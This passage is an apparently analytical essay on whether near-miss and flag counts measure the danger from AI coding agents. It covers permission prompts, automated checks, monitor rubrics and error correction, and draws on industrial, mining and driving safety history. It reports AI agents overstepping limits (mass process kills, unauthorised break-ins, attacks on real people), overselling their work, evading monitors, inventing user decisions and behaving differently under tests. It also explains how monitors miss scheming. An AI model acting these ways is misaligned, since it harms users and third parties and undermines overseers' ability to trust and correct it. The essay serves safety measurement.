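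The study does give reasons for interruptions among users in general, based on a sample of 500,000. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. None of these categories is about danger. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, and so may some of the remaining third of interruptions, for which the study lists no reason. But if people interrupt mainly to steer the work, *o* is much larger than the part of the count that could warn of an accident.

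In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening, while 65% named a misunderstood task. This seems to differ from Anthropic's result, but the two are compatible because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted events. In the survey, a developer who stopped one dangerous command all year would count the same as one who stopped them daily.

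Claude Code's own pauses were also mostly about the work. In 35% of them it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely stop to ask, although about 69% of their data comes from Claude Code. The findings may differ because of the users, the period or what each team counted as asking.

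### How attention fades

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen by more than half in five months, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt stop reading it. If so, the lower refusal rate doesn't show that the agent had fewer near misses.

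*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

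The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Detection also got worse as prompts accumulated. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. But in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners also said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

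Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no projects to lose, so real users may well be more careful. The catch rate also leaves out false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. The automated check did not block every command, since Gusto, one of the companies using it, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic's other evidence, including a severity grading of flagged real sessions, supports the same conclusion. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that moderate flaws in the study's design would be unlikely to reverse it.

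Testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of danger probably matters too, since people caught a larger share in two studies where danger was common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two-thirds of them. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were out of bounds, and people blocked about three-fifths of those.

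These tests differed in much more than how often danger appeared. For instance, Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, and some scored well by refusing almost everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Still, the share of threats people catch when danger is common may be much higher than the share they catch in ordinary work, where almost every prompt is harmless.

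Attention also varies between people and actions, so a single average is hard to apply. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. A record of refusals is therefore likely to be more complete for deletions than for actions such as reading a file that contains passwords.

Wu and colleagues' sample included 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these developers reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. These are self-reports from a sample that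 does not represent all developers, but if the pattern holds more widely, records of human interventions are least complete for the systems where an accident would do the most damage.

### Better review, more near misses

The table shows the rates from Anthropic's study applied to 1,000 dangerous commands, assuming that each stopped command is logged as a near miss.

| Reviewer | Stopped and logged | Got through |
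|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 170 | 830 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 50 | 950 |
| People, average | 136 | 864 |
| Automated check | 890 | 110 |

Moving from human to automated review raises the number of logged near misses from 136 to 890 and cuts the number of dangerous commands that get through from 864 to 110. The chance of harm falls by about 87%, but someone who treated the near-miss count as a measure of danger would conclude that the agent had become more than six times as dangerous. Reviewer fatigue leads to the opposite error. The count drops from 170 at the start of a session to 50 at the fiftieth prompt, which looks like progress, but it drops because tired reviewers let through an additional 120 dangerous commands.

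Dividing each count by its capture rate corrects both errors and gives 1,000 every time, which is the number of dangerous commands the agent issued. That number doesn't measure the risk to the user, because the automated check also lowers the conditional accident probability.

The correction works here only because the researchers planted the dangerous commands and knew how many there were. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many dangerous commands programmers have approved. A company could estimate its own detection rate by occasionally planting harmless imitations of such commands in real sessions, but it would need many of them. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a hundred planted commands would produce only about 14 refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

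### When people no longer see the prompts

Many users no longer answer permission prompts one by one. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A dangerous command that matches such a rule never produces a prompt, so no refusal can be recorded.

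On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The software returns to manual approvals only if the agent makes no progress, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Humans should therefore refuse fewer actions, even if the agent proposes as many dangerous ones as before.

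Cursor, a competing programming tool, handles blocks in a similar way. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. After most blocks, the agent uses the reviewer's explanation to continue in a safer way. In those cases the blocked action may have been a near miss, but no human intervened, and the only evidence is in the reviewer's log.

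## What automated monitors flag when no harm follows

Claude Code, working inside Anthropic, once tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs that run on shared machines). It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Anthropic reports that its automated check flagged the commands before they ran, so the near miss was recorded as a flagged episode without a human having to notice the danger.

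Other monitors review a session only after it has ended, too late to prevent harm. Like human interventions, their flags can mark harmless work as well as near misses.

Software does not get tired as people do. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session lasted. But the number of flags can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger.

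### From transcript to flag

Monitoring starts with a transcript, a log of the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, and often the agent's written reasoning. A second AI model compares the transcript with a rubric, which defines the behaviour in question and explains how to handle doubtful cases. If the model finds the behaviour, it assigns a severity level, and people review the worst cases.

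In outline, the system OpenAI used to monitor its own coding agents in March 2026 reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end, gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level, and alerted staff (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By October the company had more automated steps. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer may clear sessions that the previous one flagged, so a published count means little unless the company also gives the layer at which it counted.

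What a monitor finds also depends on which transcripts it scans. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models after a misconfiguration connected some cybersecurity tests to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

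Break-ins are harm events rather than near misses, but near misses would be counted in the same way. The first scan of the wider set left 9.2 million transcripts, almost 2% of the total, and the second left four. The rate also depended on the denominator, since three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000 and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. About 472 million transcripts in the wider set showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in was hardly possible in them. The number of sessions in which the model could reach outside systems would be a more useful measure of exposure.

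The number of flags also depends on what the transcripts contain. OpenAI's monitor could read the agents' reasoning as well as their commands. If a company stopped storing that reasoning, or switched to a model that wrote less of it, the monitor would have less to flag even if the agents behaved as before.

### How a rubric shapes the count

In 2026 researchers used AI models to check 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. Some sessions came from the SWE-chat collection of Baumann and colleagues, and the rest from the researchers' own work. In "overselling", an agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. In "monitor evasion", an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission.

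The researchers counted a session as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences. Flagrant behaviour was blatant and persistent, or came with evidence of malicious intent. Significant consequences included damage that is hard to reverse and unreviewed code going straight into live use. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, or roughly 160 sessions each if the rates cover the whole set.

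Either criterion was enough for a severe rating, so a severe case did not have to involve harm. In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user a series of questions, but it was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented all sixteen decisions and saved them as the user's own in a file that other agents would rely on. The user noticed and objected, and the change was reversed as a result. The session was rated severe under the rubric for flagrancy alone, and it was a near miss by the definitions used here. A session in which unreviewed code broke a live service would have counted the same, so the two rates mix near misses with harm events.

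The researchers gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a plain description of each behaviour and had it draft the rubric. They edited the draft, tried it on 100 randomly chosen sessions and rewrote it where the severe verdicts looked wrong. Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, then challenged the severe verdicts by writing the strongest case that the behaviour was absent and deciding whether to overturn each one. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

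A model from a rival company is a sensible choice for challenging the judge's verdicts, since it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the judge. But it challenged only sessions that the judge had called severe, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed cases. Under the rubric, the judge also had to treat unknown facts as grounds for "not severe". Omissions, such as a required review that the agent never started, were hard to catch because the judge had to check the whole transcript for them. Without the full codebase, it was not always possible to tell how much a skipped test mattered. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

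Other choices raised the count. The judge had to rate each session at its worst point, so a session still counted if the agent skipped a check and ran it later. A rubric that excluded mistakes the agent had repaired would have produced lower rates from the same transcripts.

Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one user's sessions, and leaving them out would cut the rate to about 1%. The researchers suggest that this user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, and the agents broke several of them. Many other sessions required no review, so there was nothing to evade. The rate should therefore be calculated using only sessions that contained a check. A company that adds review rules could see its count of evasions rise even as its safeguards improve, because its agents have more rules to break.

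The researchers also broke down the results by model but warned against comparing them. Developers use different models for different tasks, and each model's sessions were a different non-random subset. A model that people trust with live systems has more opportunities for severe mistakes than one they use to fix typos. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks, much as a fair comparison of self-driving cars would test them on the same roads.

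### OpenAI's thousand alerts and its zero

OpenAI's figures cover far more activity. Tarre reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was not monitored.

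If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. The rate of severe monitor evasion in the 8,600 sessions was nearly 400 times higher. The difference is very weak evidence of whose agents behaved better, because the two projects looked for different behaviours and set their own thresholds.

Many of the 1,000 alerts also came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The company can presumably tell which ones, but Tarre doesn't say how many there were, so outsiders can't subtract them. Heavy testing in a given month would therefore make that month look more dangerous.

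The monitor never gave a real conversation its highest rating. How far this zero rules out scheming depends on the share of scheming cases the monitor would detect. If it detected half of them, it would miss all of a group of five only about 3% of the time, so a zero would be good evidence that there were very few. If it detected one in twenty, there could be twenty cases and it would still miss them all about 36% of the time.

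OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. Misses are probably most common at the top level, because a scheming agent has a reason to hide its scheming.

OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor works. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels and found further cases that people might have missed. Tarre doesn't say how many reports there were. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such cases would catch all ten about one time in twenty. Employees can also report only what they notice, and those cases are probably the easiest for a monitor to catch. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

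The uncovered 0.1% could amount to 10,000 sessions in every ten million. This gap matters more than a random one of the same size would, because the uncovered sessions are in custom and local setups, where a monitor's record on standard setups may not apply.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman report that a later three-week exercise by outsiders, which focused partly on how much agent activity the company monitored, found a number of new weaknesses. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about monitoring directly. An absence of flags is reassuring only if monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and are themselves trustworthy, and the evaluators would check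 all three.

Individual flags can lead to the kind of learning Shrishak had in mind, even when the total is hard to interpret. In one case Tarre describes, an agent ran into an access restriction, tried to get around it, and then settled on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the behaviour. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

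### Serious harm among flagged sessions

Anthropic has tried to measure how often flagged sessions contain real harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, from a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace (0) to irreversible damage across a whole company (10). Deleting rows from a live database rated a 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates cases where the agent overreached from cases where it correctly carried out a destructive request.

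Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions that used the automated check. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but a user choosing between the two modes would want the share of all sessions. The hypothetical figures below show how much the two measures can differ.

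| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

The two modes could be equally dangerous, with the automated check looking better only because the pipeline flags more of its harmless sessions. That could happen if, for instance, the pipeline tends to flag sessions in which the check has blocked something. If the pipeline instead flagged sessions with the automated check less often than manual ones, the true gap would be wider than 6.3% against 2.4%. Anthropic's account does not give the flag rates needed to tell which is the case.

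The users may also have differed. The automated check was not yet the default in May and June, so its users had chosen it, perhaps for different kinds of work. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids these problems because both reviewers reviewed the same commands. Together, the two results make it likely that the automated check prevents serious harm, but the regraded sessions don't show how much.

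### Nine true flags and a thousand false ones

Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 0.01% of the harmless ones, which comes to nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the monitor is very accurate, because harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about a million to one.

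When the behaviour is more common, a larger share of the flags is correct. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The models raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of their flags were correct. That is a much higher share than in the example, but it still leaves reviewers reading a great many false alarms.

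In principle, a company can correct a count for errors of both kinds. Let *f* be the share of sessions that the monitor flags, *d* the share that are dangerous, *c* the capture rate and *h* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. The flags consist of the dangerous sessions it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong:

$$f = c\,d + h\,(1 - d)$$

Solving for *d* gives the correction:

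$$d = \frac{f - h}{c - h}$$

In the example, *f* is 1,009 in ten million, *h* is 1,000 in ten million and *c* is 0.9. The formula correctly gives one in a million, or ten dangerous sessions. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in *h* causes a large error in the result. The table shows what happens if the company believes the false-alarm rate is 0.01% but the actual rate is slightly different. Every row has ten dangerous sessions.

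| Actual false-alarm rate | Sessions flagged | Estimated dangerous sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009% | 909 | −101 |
| 0.010% | 1,009 | 10 |
| 0.011% | 1,109 | 121 |

If the assumed false-alarm rate is off by one per 100,000 sessions, the estimate of dangerous sessions can change from ten to 121, or to a negative number. An error in the capture rate changes the estimate much less. If the monitor caught 45% of dangerous sessions instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would be five instead of ten.

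Measuring the false-alarm rate more precisely does not help much. To know it to within about 1%, a company would need to observe around 10,000 false alarms, which would take 100 million harmless sessions. A 1% error would still shift the estimate of dangerous sessions by 11, more than the true total of ten. Even if the company knew the rate exactly, chance would often move the number of false flags by 30 or more. If dangerous sessions doubled from ten to twenty, the monitor would flag only nine more, too few to notice in the total number of flags.

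It is better to have people read the flagged sessions. At ten minutes each, 1,009 sessions take about 168 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. If the readers judge correctly, they find the nine true cases, and dividing nine by the capture rate gives ten without using the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, they would have to read 100,000 sessions, or nearly 17,000 hours of work.

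Real transcripts can also take far longer than ten minutes to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, after agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them. In its report, METR still expressed doubts about whether the AI had described the agents' actions accurately.

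Human review of flagged sessions does not reveal what the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor missed one dangerous session among the nearly ten million it did not flag. A random check of 10,000 of those would find it about one time in a thousand. Companies therefore test monitors on known cases, but real cases are scarce. METR (2025) noted a lack of public, labelled examples from realistic agent work, which limits how well anyone can measure a monitor's accuracy. It released 10,919 labelled transcripts to help address this shortage.

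Artificial attacks are easier to produce, but the results depend heavily on which ones the testers choose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them (*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, 2026). If nine cases are confirmed, that range implies a total of nine to twelve, which is narrow enough for most purposes. But real cases may not resemble any of the test sets, and if the monitor missed 90% of them, nine confirmed cases would imply a total of ninety.

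Improving a monitor also changes the number of actions it flags. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with artificial cases, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. If the miss rate on real traffic fell by the same amount, the check would flag about 6% more dangerous actions without any change in the agents.

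### When agents suspect a test

Tests don't fully resolve these difficulties. Although the tester knows the right answers and can give every model the same tasks, many models now consider whether they are in a test, and some behave differently as a result.

Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of a pre-release test by AISI, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. A model can consider this without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, described in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate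 of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. If the result holds more widely, a developer who moved from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 could see recorded cheating fall partly because the newer model is better at recognising tests.

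The bias can also make models look worse in tests. Researchers at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. The results did change when the model was told what the test measured, and the correct objective moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This fits with peralice's experiment, where the added line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. A developer can't correct for the bias with one fixed factor, because it depends on what each model infers the test is measuring.

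Records from real use avoid much of this problem, which is partly why the researchers who judged the 8,600 sessions chose real transcripts. But agents can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A rubric that excused bad behaviour when the model appeared to believe that nothing was real would have excluded this attack. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence despite the model's apparent belief.

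Real records also depend on monitors being able to follow what agents do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. If so, monitors will catch a smaller share of the episodes they should flag, and a company that keeps the same monitor and rubric could report fewer flagged episodes each year without its agents becoming any safer.

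## Whether close calls have predicted serious accidents

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked on accident prevention for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 typical workplace accidents, 300 would injure nobody, 29 would cause minor injuries and one would cause a major injury. These figures formed the original accident triangle. Heinrich also wrote in the first edition of his book that all 330 accidents had the same cause. If so, a manager could estimate the risk of a disaster by counting harmless accidents, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

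### The accident triangle and its critics

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the data are lost. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) traces how he changed the claim between editions but kept the same numbers. The second edition dropped the statement about a single cause and called the accidents "similar", and the third added that they involved the same person. The fourth, in 1959, gave the source as a study of over 5,000 cases. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) puts the number at about 50,000. With 5,000 cases, Heinrich's ratio would require files on more than 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody. Manuele doubts that such files existed, since companies rarely kept them.

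Heinrich also defined "major injury" broadly, as any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. Most of these cases were neither deaths nor fractures, so even a sound ratio would have provided little information about fatal accidents.

The more important objection is that severe accidents often have different causes. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give that worker a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt. American insurance data also support the objection. Between 1999 and 2003, compensation claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. Costs are an imperfect measure of severity, since rising medical prices can move the same injury into a higher cost band. But *Fatal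 and non-fatal occupational accidents*, which compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones, also found that the fatal ones differed in type and contributing factors.

Tracking the total number of events can mislead a manager about the risk of serious injury. Suppose a site has 1,000 slips a year, one of which causes a serious injury, and ten falls from height, five of which cause serious injuries. A campaign that halves the slips cuts total events from 1,010 to 510, about 50%, but expected serious injuries drop only from 6 to 5.5, about 8%.

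Defenders of near-miss counting can accept this and still make the narrower claim that close calls predict serious accidents with the same causes. The evidence on shared causes is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found distinct causes for minor and severe events and another, by Wright and van der Schaaf, that found consistent ones. Even Manuele allows an exception for frequent accidents involving a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or electrical contact. A study by the safety consultancy BST, described in The Safety Mag, recommends tracking high-risk situations such as missing controls and badly designed equipment. Injury tables may not separate a bruise from a falling load, which can signal a risk of worse accidents, from a bruise from bumping into someone in a hallway.

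### Davis-Besse and Texas City

One of the clearest warnings on record came from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators cut back the emergency water supply because a misleading water-level reading convinced them that the reactor had plenty. They found the fault after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and its fuel was not damaged.

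Eighteen months after the Ohio event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the water level in the same way and cut back the emergency water supply. This time the reactor had been running near full power, and they took more than two hours to stop the leak. Part of the core melted. Two of the manufacturer's engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, recognised the danger after the Ohio event and urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. The presidential commission on the accident found that those instructions had not reached the plants.

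Managers at BP's Texas City refinery tracked the rate of personal injuries, which had little to do with the accident that followed. On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The site's injury rate in the previous year had been the lowest in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which share few causes with an overfilled tower.

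Texas City did have relevant close calls. The Safety Board found that there had been eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and that liquid levels in the tower had been high during most start-ups. The company had not investigated them. A count of tower overfills would have been a far better warning than a count of injuries.

The two cases support the narrower claim about shared causes, but they can't show how reliably close calls predict serious accidents. People remember Davis-Besse because Three Mile Island followed. Other plants may have had equally alarming events with no disaster afterwards, and a fair test must include those events.

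### A test on 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore came close to such a test by including mines whether or not anyone later died there. Even if nobody gets hurt, American mines must report certain dangerous events, including roof falls, explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. Yorio and Moore combined these reports with injury records from 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 and examined whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Their data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

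Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which one additional event multiplies the odds of a death in the following year. A ratio of 1 means the event has no predictive value. The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and the other three kinds of event.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
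| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent predictive power came from exposure, since large mines have more of every kind of event, including deaths. After adjustment for exposure, the two most common kinds of injury no longer predicted deaths, but dangerous events without injury still did. This fits both Texas City and Manuele's exception, because a roof fall that misses everyone has more in common with a fatal roof fall than a sprained wrist does.

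The remaining effect is small. Ten additional no-injury events would multiply the odds of a death by about 1.22, so a mine with a 1% chance of a death in the next year would have a chance of about 1.2%. Even this may overstate how well the reports predict deaths, because the adjustment did not include the type of mine, and nearly half were sand and gravel mines. An underground coal mine can have both more roof falls and more deaths than a gravel pit, so the reports may partly show which kinds of mine are dangerous rather than whether a particular mine is getting worse.

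### Near-crashes on ordinary roads

In the 100-Car study, published in 2006, researchers at Virginia Tech tested the idea on ordinary drivers. They fitted 100 cars in the Washington area with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded about two million miles of driving over roughly a year. Software searched the data for signs of trouble such as hard braking, and reviewers watched the video. The researchers defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

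The main analysis covered 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes (about 11 for every crash) and 8,295 less serious incidents. The drivers did not have to report anything, which avoided a common source of missing data, but the software could miss a close call in which nobody braked or swerved.

Feng Guo and colleagues used these data in 2010 to test near-crashes as a surrogate measure, a frequent event used in place of a rare accident. They required that near-crashes and crashes have similar causes and that their frequencies be strongly associated. They compared the sequences of events that led to each and found no evidence of different causes. Drivers with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes.

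The researchers then examined how the choice of data affected estimates of the risk from factors such as distraction. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made the estimates more precise, because there were many more events to analyse, but the estimated risks were consistently lower than those from crashes alone. They judged near-crashes useful in small studies with too few crashes to analyse.

The study by Guo and colleagues is better evidence than an anecdote, but it doesn't address a safety manager's question, which is whether near-crashes predict later accidents. It compared crashes and near-crashes from the same period instead of testing a forecast against later crashes, and most of the crashes were minor. The study supports using near-crashes to learn which behaviour is risky, but gives much weaker support for using them to predict when a fleet will have its first death.

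Self-driving cars are also less stable than human drivers, which makes them harder to compare over time. A person who brakes late in March will probably brake late in April, but a software update can change the behaviour of every car in a fleet overnight.

### Do disengagements predict crashes?

An early study of California's reports, with data up to January 2017, found one accident for every 178 disengagements, according to Ward. This ratio is not a reliable way to estimate accidents from disengagement counts, because many accidents involve no disengagement. A car that another driver hits at a red light, for example, may have had no reason to disengage. Of the 168 crashes that Song and colleagues analysed, 127 happened without a disengagement.

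Ward also describes research on the reports up to 2019, which found that disengagements started by the automated system became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of those started by drivers stayed high. A forecast based on total disengagements therefore depends on the share of each kind.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case against using disengagements to forecast safety. The group had earlier used statistical models to forecast Waymo's disengagements from 51 months of its data. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests, but state that the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator".

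Their first reason is that the human supervisor changes along with the car. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so the disengagement rate can fall partly because they catch a smaller share of the car's mistakes. Tired programmers similarly refuse fewer dangerous commands. The remaining mistakes may also be harder for a person to correct in time, so the chance that a mistake causes an accident can rise while the number of disengagements falls.

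Their second reason is that a downward trend over several years doesn't mean every update made the car safer. The most important forecast for safety is for the newest version, which has the least data. If an update doubles a fleet's rate of dangerous errors, a model fitted to the old trend will still predict improvement until enough new failures have occurred to change the trend.

Zhao and colleagues still see value in near misses, and call studying them a powerful way to find flaws and to judge how far a system is from its safety target. A forecast could also serve as one input to a safety assessment if analysts first removed unnecessary takeovers and added the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. Its stated confidence would also have to be accurate, so that events given a 99% chance happened about 99% of the time. Hardly anyone has tested such forecasts at confidence levels that high.

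### The crash rates a forecast would have to match

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to check forecasts of ordinary crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It included only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years.

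Waymo has since published its own results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The insurance institute's study, which is more independent but also relies on Waymo for the mileage, likewise found that the cars crash much less often than people do.

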